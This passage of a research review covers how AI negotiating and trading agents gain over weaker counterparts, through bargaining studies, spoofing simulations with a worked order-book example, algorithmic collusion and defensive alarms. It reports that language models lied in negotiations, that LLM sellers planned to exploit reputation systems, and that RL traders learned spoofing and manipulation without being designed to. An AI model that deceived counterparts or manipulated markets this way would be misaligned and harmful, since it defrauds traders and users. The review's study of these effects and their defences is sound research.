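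A ranking by capability can mislead when the two agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen).

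When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu conclude that the provider predicts who captures the surplus more reliably than capability rank does. These games show how a model plays buyer and seller, but they can't settle that claim because both sides are equally strong.

Liang and Xu also matched the three flagship models against one another. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus across its games with the other two.

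| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller, so a firm's choice between them would depend on whether it was buying or selling. These results show that models of similar rank can bargain very differently. No game matched a strong model from one provider with a weak model from another, so the results don't show whether a large gap in capability still matters when the providers differ.

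When both models came from one provider, the stronger model did get more. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the surplus when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. This agrees with Project Deal, which also compared two models from a single company.

Patience affected the split of the surplus more than either provider or capability did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay. In games between flagship models, buyers took 81% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 46% when they were much less patient. Greater patience earns a larger share even when both sides reason perfectly, so an agent that gains from it is not necessarily exploiting its counterpart's limited reasoning.

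Liang and Xu also varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, which changed how quickly it reached a deal but not how the two sides split the surplus. This adds little support to the finding of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, because GPT-5.2 was apparently playing a copy of itself at the same effort level, so neither side had a reasoning advantage to exploit.

Outside bargaining, the link between size and success can be weak. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, matched ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in five games and found a correlation of only 0.37 between size and payoff. In the auction game, the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth, whatever the others did. IBM's smallest Granite model did this consistently and scored at least as well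 as models more than 20 times its size.

In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model did not swerve in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. The 8-billion version scored about 70 out of 100, and the other two each scored over 87. Each game lasted one round, so the models could not learn about their opponents from earlier moves. The scores reflect how well each model's usual behavior suited the game and the other models it met.

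### People against people and against AI

Studies that compare people with AI negotiators often don't have them bargain with each other. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for every other colour, so players could gain by trading chips they valued less for chips they valued more. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups made up entirely of one kind of AI agent.

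In the three-colour version, groups of people captured 59% of the possible gains, and groups of GPT-4o agents captured up to 62%. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, which other people often refused. GPT-4o agents often offered more chips than they asked for, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that a more demanding opponent could exploit this generosity, but no GPT-4o agent in the experiment faced one.

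Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, made a similar comparison using the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining in words with a copy of itself, settled at medians from $225,000 to $228,500. The models were worse sellers than buyers by this measure, but the comparison can't show how a person would have done against them.

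Direct trials are rarer. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had students at an American business school negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. But the students were always the sellers, so part of the gap may come from the roles rather than the negotiators.

In a second exercise, the students negotiated a job offer with seven issues, such as salary and start date, and played both roles. They took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 negotiations, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while added software prompted GPT-5 to track the other side's interests and plan ahead. Together, the trials suggest that GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, could haggle over a price better than these students and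 roughly match them on a more complicated deal.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations against the entrants' agents, too few per agent to rank them reliably. People's impressions of the negotiations correlated with those that other agents reported (0.54), which suggests that a warm style makes a similar impression on people and agents.

### Where the advantage comes from

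If a stronger agent gains by modelling its counterpart, it should treat different counterparts differently and earn more as a result. Some of the gains reported so far don't require adapting to the counterpart. In the simulated purchases, GPT-3.5 as a seller gave every buyer a large discount, with only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. DeepSeek-R1 profited from GPT-3.5's weakness as a seller, but a weak buyer profited almost as much.

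Many buyers also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. If the budget was higher than the retail price, the seller sometimes raised its price towards the budget, and some buyers accepted. The seller could do this without knowing how deeply the buyer reasoned. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got worse prices even when the seller didn't inflate its offer. The average discount was almost 9 points smaller at the worst budget level than at the best.

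Other losses come from poor arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini reached contracts that lost money for one side in 36% of its supply-chain negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. It was bargaining with a copy of itself, so a stronger opponent did not cause the mistake. Across all the models, the most common error was a buyer agreeing to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The three flagships never accepted such a contract when they played copies of themselves.

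An ambitious opening offer may also help against any opponent. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) matched six models in a buying and selling game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. In games between copies of the same model, the opening offer correlated strongly with the final price (0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

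Gemini-3-Pro, the most successful flagship in the supply-chain games, opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. Similarly, in Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. These examples don't prove that a higher opening offer caused the higher price. Still, an agent could follow the rule "open high and concede slowly" without forming any view of its counterpart.

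Deception is harder to classify, because a lie works only if the other side believes it, but a liar may tell everybody the same story. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in negotiations over price alone. The researchers suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are harder to check in a price negotiation. Lying was not essential, since Grok 4 got competitive results with a lie rate of 11%.

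#### Leverage and preferences

A negotiator that models the other side should consider what happens to each side if the talks fail. Shah and colleagues tested this by changing the house-sale prompts in six ways, so that one side or both had a strong or weak alternative and more time or less. GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions when it also had details of the house and its neighbourhood. The small reasoning model o4-mini settled at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, when the buyer had the stronger position.

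Both sides in these games were the same model, so either side's failure to use its leverage could have produced these prices. The models were also small. The stronger models in the supply-chain games did respond to one form of leverage, patience. Their buyers got more of the surplus when they were more patient than the seller, but the effect was smaller than theory predicts. If both sides had reasoned perfectly, the buyer would have got 13% of the surplus in its worst case and 91% in its best. The actual shares were 46% and 81%.

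Modelling a counterpart also involves working out what it wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues, with each side privately giving the issues different weights. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. The agents reached agreement 96% of the time but missed that outcome in 77% of deals. A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well.

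After each negotiation, the researchers gave a model the transcript and one side's payoffs and asked it what the other side cared about most. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. They then changed only the payoffs the model was given and kept the transcript the same. The model was right 67% of the time when its side's priorities matched the other side's, and 52% of the time when they were the reverse. It was partly assuming that both sides had the same priorities.

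Li and colleagues also found that the model correctly predicted the partner's answer to the same question 72.5% of the time, even though that answer was often wrong. They take this as evidence that agents track the conversation better than they track their partner's mental state. The agreement may be partly an artefact, because a single model answered all the questions for both sides and would tend to interpret the same transcript the same way.

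Pairs with more accurate readings made only slightly better deals. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. An agent can respond well to things it can't report, so its answers to the questions may understate the information it used. But the results give little reason to think that these agents did well by understanding their partners.

#### Evidence that modelling helps

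The best results in the chip-trading game came from agents that did model the other players. These agents, which were not language models, listed the values that each of the other players might place on each colour. Suppose an agent offers a green chip for a blue one and another player refuses. That player must value blue at 50 cents or more, or it would have gained from the swap. The agent crosses out the lower values, which raises its average estimate for blue from 55 cents to 75, and adjusts its next offer.

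Groups of these agents captured 74–80% of the possible gains, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o. The agents estimated what the other players valued, but not what those players believed. They also made no calculation errors and accepted every profitable offer, and Qian and colleagues didn't test how much each feature contributed. The result can't show exploitation either, because it measures the total gains of groups whose members all used the same method.

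Liang and Xu found signs that buyers went a step further and considered what sellers would infer from their offers. A buyer with high demand can gain by passing for one with low demand, because the seller then expects less profit to share. High-demand buyers attempted this at a rate of about 14%, compared with about 1% for low-demand buyers, who had no use for it. But buyers attempted it least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they should do so most. They seem to have recognised the tactic without working out when it was most useful.

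*PieArena* comes closest to testing whether considering the other side would help a weaker agent catch up. The software that assisted GPT-5 in the job negotiation has two modules. One prompts the model to take the other side's perspective and infer its preferences, and the other sets goals and tactics for each round. The researchers tried it with many models, including in job negotiations between copies of the same model. They scored the total value that both sides created:

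| Negotiators | Without the modules | With the modules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of students | 0.87 | – |

The modules also narrowed the gaps when different models negotiated with each other, but they made no significant difference to GPT-5's share when it haggled with students over the property. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already do what the modules prompt weaker ones to do.

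If so, part of the stronger agents' advantage comes from considering the other side. But the two modules were always used together, so the weaker models may instead have gained from better planning or from a running record of what each side had offered. The table also reports joint value, which both sides can share. An agent that understands its counterpart's priorities can find a better trade for both or demand more in exchange for what the counterpart wants most.

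Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the model and instructions the same and changing only what the agent knows about its counterpart. Li and colleagues propose giving agents more or less information about a partner's preferences before the talks begin. Xie and colleagues did something similar in their hide-and-seek game, where GPT-5.4 made better choices when they told it what its opponent believed. A negotiation experiment could add a third group of agents that receive false information about the counterpart. An agent that opens high with everyone would get much the same terms in all three groups, while one that relies on its model of the counterpart would do best with accurate information and worst with false information.

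## Trading agents and less sophisticated traders

A trading agent usually faces many anonymous traders and sees only their prices and orders, whereas a negotiating agent can study the moves of a single counterpart. The trading agent can rarely tell who placed an order, let alone how deeply that trader reasons. But if enough traders respond to prices and orders in a predictable way, the agent can profit from their combined response without knowing anything about them individually.

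Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A bid is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell at or above one. Traders can see the list and can cancel their own orders any time before a trade.

A noise trader buys and sells for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, such as needing cash. On average, noise traders lose to anyone who knows that value, however deeply either side reasons. Other traders study the order book to work out what an asset is worth. Spoofers mislead them about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, and profit when people trade on the false signal. Spoofing is illegal, as Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) note.

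### How false orders move a price

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated traders who learn from the order book with a simple rule. To judge whether a bid at a given price will succeed, the trader looks at recent orders. Bids at that price or lower that led to a trade count as successes, and so do asks at that price or lower. Bids at that price or higher that found no seller count as failures. The trader estimates

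chance of success = successes / (successes + failures)

and picks the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a share is worth 104 to such a trader and the best bid in the book is 101. A spoofer then bids for 200 shares at 100. Once these bids go unfilled for long enough, the trader counts them as 200 failed bids at every price up to 100.

| Bid | Gain if it succeeds | Successes and failures before | Expected gain before | Successes and failures after | Expected gain after |
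|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 4 and 6 | 2.0 | 4 and 206 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 and 4 | 2.4 | 6 and 204 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 3 | 7 and 3 | 2.1 | 7 and 3 | 2.1 |
| 102 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 1.6 | 8 and 2 | 1.6 |

The trader would have bid 100 but now bids 101. Suppose nine such traders arrive, and the spoofer has ten shares bought for 99 each. Without the false bids, it could sell one share to the existing bidder at 101 and nine at 100, for a profit of 11. With them, it sells all ten at 101 for a profit of 20, then cancels the false bids. The extra 9 comes from the nine buyers, who each pay 1 more.

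The spoofer exploited these buyers' limited reasoning. A buyer who wondered why someone would post 200 bids just below the best price might have ignored them and bid 100. The spoofer could rely on some traders taking orders at face value, so it didn't have to estimate how deeply any of them reasoned.

Sellers trade with the best bid first, so the spoofer's false bids won't be filled while a genuine bid at 101 is ahead of them. Once that bid is gone, the spoofer has to cancel before the next seller arrives, or it will buy shares it doesn't want. Wang, Hoang and colleagues assumed that their spoofer could react instantly, so its false orders never led to a trade.

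### When traders adapt to spoofing

In the full simulation, 28 or 65 traders traded one asset for 10,000 time steps. The nine settings differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it. Each trader used either the learning rule or a "zero-intelligence" rule, under which the trader ignored most of the order book and sought a random profit margin. The spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid. The book normally held about 12 units on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

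Spoofing hurt the more sophisticated traders. When every trader kept the rule it had used before the spoofer arrived, prices rose in every setting. In the smaller market, the learning traders lost a combined 184 on average, about 1% of all the traders' gains from trade, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. In the larger market, the learning traders lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40.

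The spoofer gained much less than its victims lost. The researchers tested a version that bought one unit cheaply and later sold it at a higher price. False orders raised its profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. Most of its profit came from knowing that the price tends to return to its long-run average. It might have gained more from spoofing by trading more than one unit.

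The researchers then let the traders choose their rules again, knowing the spoofer was there, and looked for new equilibria. The table shows results for the larger market when traders could observe the asset's value with medium accuracy. A range appears where a setting had more than one equilibrium.

| Fluctuation in value | Learning traders, no spoofer | Learning traders, with spoofer | Traders' total surplus, no spoofer | Traders' total surplus, with spoofer |
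|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
| Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| High | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

With low or medium fluctuation, learning from the order book was still profitable, so many traders kept doing it despite the false orders. With high fluctuation, they all stopped, which protected them from the spoofer but deprived them of the genuine information in the book. Total surplus fell by about 5%. Some of this drop may be due to which equilibrium the search found, because traders in some of the smaller markets could settle on ignoring the book even without a spoofer.

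*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that spoofing can persist even when all traders best-respond to one another. In its model, traders also cancel orders for innocent reasons, so others can't tell which orders are genuine and can't simply dismiss every order that might be false. A trader who sometimes falls for spoofing may therefore be using the best rule available, and a successful spoofer may be exploiting others' lack of information rather than poor reasoning.

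In simulations, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and much less harmful to other traders, in markets with plenty of genuine orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that used the order book to predict short-term price moves. Spoofing hurt the fast traders, and their losses grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit.

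### Manipulation learned by trial and error

A trading program can learn to manipulate a market even if no one designed it to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader, trained only to maximise profit, began to spoof when it could place and cancel orders.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a small neural network learned a trading cycle that began with buying shares and pushing up the price, and ended with selling them. Its average return was 50% over 20 test runs. The network had 162 parameters and no memory. Its only inputs were its own holdings, how far the price had moved and what day it was, so it couldn't have been modelling what other traders believed. The cycle depended on square-root price impact, under which an order four times as large moves the price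 only twice as far.

Random price movements can hide opportunities for profitable price manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a method that first estimates a model of the market. Reinforcement learning did better when limited data made those estimates inaccurate, and the model-based method did better when prices were calm. Neither could find a profitable manipulation when prices were very volatile.

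An agent can also manipulate a market to profit elsewhere. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent prices, that other contracts use to settle payments. Suppose an agent holds a contract that pays it 1,000 for every point the benchmark rises. If it overpays for shares by 200 in total and this lifts the benchmark by half a point, it gains 500 on the contract, for a net profit of 300. The other party to the contract loses 500.

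Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a manipulator with a stake of this kind among zero-intelligence traders who had none. The manipulator used either a simple strategy or one learned by deep reinforcement learning. It gave up some trading profit but gained more through the benchmark. The market's total surplus from trading fell, and anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark would have lost too. Those benchmark losses don't depend on shallow reasoning, since a contract holder could understand the scheme and still have to pay. The other traders couldn't learn from experience, so the simulation doesn't show whether adaptation would make the manipulation less profitable.

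### Coordination among trading algorithms

Trading algorithms can also raise their profits by competing less with one another. Suppose two firms know that a share is worth 12 more than its current price, and that each share they buy raises the price by 1. If both best-respond to each other, each buys 4 shares and earns 16, as with the two competing producers described earlier. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 instead of 8, and each earns 3 × (12 − 6) = 18.

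The first 16 comes from knowing what the share is worth, and the extra 2 comes from coordination. But either firm could earn 20.25 by buying 4.5 units while the other still bought 3, so each has a reason to buy more than 3.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms would learn this kind of restraint on their own. In their simulated market, several algorithms are given an asset's value and trade it alongside noise traders and investors who respond only to its price. A market maker, who stands ready to trade with everyone, sets the price. The algorithms, which use Q-learning, can't communicate and have no information about whom they are trading against, but they earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of settings.

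They did this in two ways. The first arose when there was little noise trading and many investors responded to the price, so that a large price move was a good sign that somebody had traded aggressively. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones. This punished any algorithm that abandoned cautious trading, although nobody had programmed the algorithms to punish.

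When noise trading made the price less informative, this pattern broke down, but the algorithms still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Leaving aside future profits, Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value as follows:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

Suppose a bold trade earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious one always earns 8. With α = 0.2 and a correct starting estimate of 10 for the bold trade, one loss lowers the estimate to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The algorithm then switches to the cautious trade and, unless it experiments, never corrects the estimate. A first result of 30 raises the estimate to 14, which is too high, but the algorithm keeps making the bold trade, so later losses can correct the error. Over time, this makes the algorithms more cautious, and they all profit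 from one another's caution.

More noise trading therefore makes the first kind of coordination harder but increases profits from the second. In both cases, when the algorithms earned higher profits, the market was less liquid and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately.

Every trade has two sides, so the algorithms' extra profit has to come from the other participants. The algorithms would profit from noise traders even if they competed fully, because they know the asset's value and the noise traders don't. Coordination increases that profit by limiting competition among the algorithms. Neither source of profit involves working out how the other participants think. Dou and colleagues point out that the investors who respond only to price may have sensible reasons for ignoring short-term news, so their losses aren't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning.

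Some critics object to calling this behaviour collusion. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the algorithms have no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that profits from the learning flaw may not count as collusion under a definition other researchers use. The label may matter to a regulator, but it doesn't change which traders make or lose money.

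### Language models as traders and sellers

Language models can also learn to cooperate by bidding low, at least with heavy prompting. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. In one version, the resource was worth 2 to each of two agents. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the resource and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each but earn 0.9. The agents moved towards low bids when they were given an explanation of this advantage and instructions to signal cooperation and punish high bids. When instructed to consider only the current round, they played the equilibrium.

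This is weak evidence that the agents would coordinate without being told how. Larger groups also failed to reach the best joint outcome when they could see only the total of all bids. Traders in a large market usually face a similar limit, since they see prices and total volumes but not who made the trades.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how much information alone could affect who won. Three Claude Opus 4.8 agents bet against one another for 40 rounds on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each received a signal about it. One agent's signal was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's 25% of the time. In at least four of the five runs, the agent with the perfect signal ended up with almost all the money.

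Differences in information can explain this result without any modelling of opponents. If the agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, the ratio of the best-informed agent's wealth to that of the agent with 10% errors typically grows by a factor of 1.38 each round, which compounds to more than 400,000 over 40 rounds. Information didn't explain everything, though, because agents with identical signals in another market finished with different amounts.

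Sellers in simulated shops can also exploit how buyers judge their reputations. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), researchers probed the reasoning of language-model sellers, which had not been told to cheat, for signs that they intended to manipulate the reputation system. They detected an intention to exploit the opening rounds, when buyers had little feedback, at a rate of 43%, and an intention to exploit the delay before bad behaviour affects a seller's reputation at a rate of 16%. These figures measure intentions rather than profits, but the paper reports that the sellers' actions followed a similar pattern.

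Language-model traders can also be victims. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) warns that many agents reading the same news feed and following nearly identical rules could all react to a false story at once. A manipulator could then move the market without studying any of them individually. The paper's experiments didn't test this scenario directly, because they followed a single portfolio and didn't model how the agents' trades would affect prices.

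Speed is unlikely to give these agents an edge. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that one language-model trading system took about 240 seconds to reach a decision.

### Evidence from real markets

Spoofing in real markets can take less than a second. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) shows a British regulator's reconstruction of trades by a spoofer named Coscia. The sequence, which includes a genuine purchase and a genuine sale at a profit, takes about half a second, and all the prices lie between 115.81 and 115.90. People could hardly have read and answered the false orders in that time, so the orders probably misled other programs.

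Wang, Hoang and colleagues describe a study of the Korea Exchange that used records linking orders to accounts. It found that investors placed orders that were unlikely to be filled, to make the order book look unbalanced. They usually targeted volatile shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little. This fits the simulations in which spoofing was most profitable when genuine orders were scarce. But order records don't show what the victims believed, so they can't establish how deeply the victims reasoned.

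Prediction markets make it easier to see when manipulation should be profitable. Their contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. If a manipulator buys enough contracts to push the price to 70 cents, traders who still think the chance is 60% have a reason to sell. Their selling pushes the price back down, leaving the manipulator with contracts it overpaid for. But if other traders take the higher price as evidence and raise their own estimates, some of the increase lasts, and the manipulator may be able to sell to them at a profit.

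Manipulation should therefore be easiest in a market where traders are few and rely heavily on the price. Even a manipulator that loses money on its contracts can profit overall if it has an outside stake, as in the benchmark example. A political campaign, for instance, might pay to make its candidate look more popular. Someone who learns the outcome early needs neither an outside stake nor gullible traders, because buying at 60 cents is profitable once the event is certain.

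## Defences available to the weaker side

An agent can notice that something is wrong without working out what. A receiver in the ultimatum game who expects about 0.5 a round and keeps getting 0.1 has evidence that its model of the sender is wrong, even if it can't imagine a sender clever enough to pose as a random one. Alon and colleagues based the alarm mentioned earlier on this idea and added a fallback strategy that takes over when it goes off.

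### Checking moves and rewards

Bayes' rule can't show when every type on the receiver's list fits badly. The alarm makes up for this by comparing the real game with simulated games against each type. A type stays on the list only if it passes two checks after every round.

One check is to count how often each of the sender's moves appears, which works if a type's moves don't depend on what happened earlier. For other cases, Alon and colleagues use the file-compression program gzip. A repetitive list of offers compresses more than a varied one, so the receiver compares how well the real offers compress with how well 200 simulated lists do. Very few of a random sender's lists compress as well as ten offers of 0.1 in a row.

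The other check compares the receiver's total reward so far with its totals in the simulated games. A deceiver can vary its offers to pass the check on moves, but it can't take much more than the receiver expects without lowering the receiver's total.

Each check has a strictness setting. At 0.1, the real value must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated values, and at 0.3 it must lie between the 30th and 70th. A type that fails either check is permanently removed from the list, because agents in the model never change type. The alarm goes off when the list is empty.

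### The fallback

In a zero-sum game, the agent falls back on worst-case play, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the game with two payoff tables described earlier, a level-2 column player saw through a level-1 row player's bluff and won 2 points a round from it. The row player doesn't see its payoffs until the end, so only the check on moves can warn it. Once warned, it switches to the safer row. If table 1 is in force, the bottom row can lose 2 and the top row can't lose anything, so the row player plays top, which is also the honest choice. The column player's best response is middle, and both get 0.

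Worst-case play is little help in the ultimatum game, because the worst a sender can do is offer nothing, whatever the receiver does. Instead, the receiver refuses all further offers, a strategy known as grim trigger. For this strategy, Alon and colleagues drew on a model of irritation in the trust game, in which an annoyed player stops cooperating.

Permanent refusal hurts both sides, but it deters a sender who can predict it. Suppose ten rounds remain, and the receiver will start refusing after two more offers of 0.1. A sender who makes those offers keeps 0.9 twice and then nothing, for a total of 1.8. If offers of 0.3 would not trigger the alarm, the sender could keep 0.7 ten times, for a total of 7. The threat is effective in the simulations because the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works. A sender who couldn't predict the refusal would trigger it and leave both sides worse off.

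If the deceiver imitated a random sender perfectly, its offers would average 0.5 and it would gain nothing from the disguise. To profit, it has to behave differently from a random sender, and the checks limit how different it can be.

The threat works only if the receiver will carry it out. A receiver who refuses an offer of 0.1 loses 0.1, so one who reconsidered after each refusal would soon start accepting again. A deep reasoner would expect that and wait.

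### How well the alarm worked

The ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40% when the check on moves was set at 0.1 and the check on rewards at 0.3. The receiver's share can still be small after such a fall. For example, if a sender had been keeping 0.9 of every unit, a 40% cut would lower the ratio from 9 to 5.4 and raise the receiver's share of the total from 10% to only 16%.

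The sender kept posing as random, but it varied its offers and raised them enough to pass the checks. When passing was no longer worthwhile, it let the alarm go off. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to game it.

The receiver's benefit depended on how much the sender insisted on keeping. Alon and colleagues use 0.1 a round as the payoff of a fully deceived receiver. Against a sender with a threshold of 0.1, the receiver earned more than that at most settings, and twice as much at the best one. Against a sender with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both checks were at their loosest. At other settings this sender soon set off the alarm, and both sides earned very little. Part of the reduction in the income gap can therefore come from lowering the deceiver's income without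 raising the victim's.

Honest random senders also set off the alarm over a whole game, slightly less than half the time at the loosest settings and almost always at strict ones. Even at loose settings, this lowered the receiver's average from 0.5 a round to about 0.4. Such high rates are to be expected, because the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles contains only about 40% of genuine cases. Most random senders will therefore fall outside it in any given round, and the effect of a single failure is permanent.

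### Missed deception and false alarms

The trade-off is easier to calculate with a simpler alarm. Suppose the receiver divides the 12 rounds into three blocks of four. It accepts every offer until a block's offers add up to less than some limit, then refuses all later offers. A random sender offers 2.0 per block on average. A deceiver who knows the limit offers exactly the limit in each of the first two blocks. It offers 0.1 a round in the last block, because there are no later offers to refuse.

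| Limit per block | Chance that a random sender fails in a block | Receiver's total from a random sender | Receiver's total from a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.97 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 5.80 | 2.20 |
| 1.3 | 12.3% | 5.29 | 3.00 |
| 1.7 | 29.6% | 4.40 | 3.80 |

With a limit of 1.3, for example, the receiver gets an average of 2.0 from a random sender in the first block. It has an 87.7% chance of reaching the second block without a false alarm and a 76.9% chance of reaching the third, so its average total is 2.0 × (1 + 0.877 + 0.769) = 5.29.

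The deceiver never sets off this alarm, so a loose limit hurts the receiver by letting low offers pass. If one sender in ten is a deceiver, the receiver does best with no alarm, averaging 5.52. If half are deceivers, the best limit in the table is 1.3, with which the receiver averages 4.15, compared with 3.60 without an alarm.

Choosing a limit is harder in practice. The receiver can simulate honest types but not the deceiver, so it can estimate how often it will punish an honest partner but not how much deception it will miss.

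Alon and colleagues discuss several other causes of false alarms. An innocent mistake can set off the alarm, and so can unexpected generosity, since the check on rewards also has an upper limit. A receiver could remove that limit, but a generous partner may be preparing a betrayal in the last rounds. A counterpart that reasons less deeply than the agent expects can also trigger the alarm. The agent could avoid this by adding all the lower levels of reasoning to its list. Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits, and note that a warning might be enough where the two sides can communicate. They leave these changes to future work.

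### Walk-away prices

A much simpler defence is a walk-away price, or reservation price: the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the prompt forbids the buyer's agent from exceeding this price or revealing it. If the agent obeys and the price reflects the user's true limit, the user never ends up worse off than with no deal and loses no worthwhile deals.

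The rule doesn't protect the user's share of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the buyer's share as

(b − p) / (b − s)

where b is the buyer's limit, s the seller's and p the price. If the limits are 100 and 60, a price of 99 respects both but gives the buyer only 2.5% of the surplus.

An opponent that reasons more deeply can gain by discovering the weaker side's limit and stopping just short of it. Sometimes it can discover the limit just by asking. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is asking $15,000 for a used car. The owner will accept $12,000 but has told the agent to keep that secret, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest acceptable price. An agent that answers truthfully could cost its owner up to $3,000 without selling below $12,000.

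Keeping quiet about a private limit may not be enough to hide it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists other clues, including response times, the size and pattern of concessions, and the number of rounds before offers settle. Suppose the car seller drops from $15,000 to $13,500 and then to $12,750. The second concession is half the first, and if the buyer expects that pattern to continue, it can calculate that the concessions will total $3,000 and estimate the seller's limit at $12,000.

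*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that current language models often fail to exploit a counterpart's limit even when they know it, although some sellers in the simulated purchases described earlier raised their prices towards a buyer's disclosed budget.

If a seller can find the highest price a buyer will pay, the buyer can defend itself by setting that limit below what the item is worth to it, though it will lose some deals. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the seller always pushes the price up to the buyer's limit. With a limit of 100, the buyer gains nothing. With a limit of 80, it gains 20 half the time and makes no deal the other half, for an average gain of 10. But the buyer has to be willing to walk away from a price of 85, and a seller that suspects it isn't will hold out.

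### Automatic profit checks

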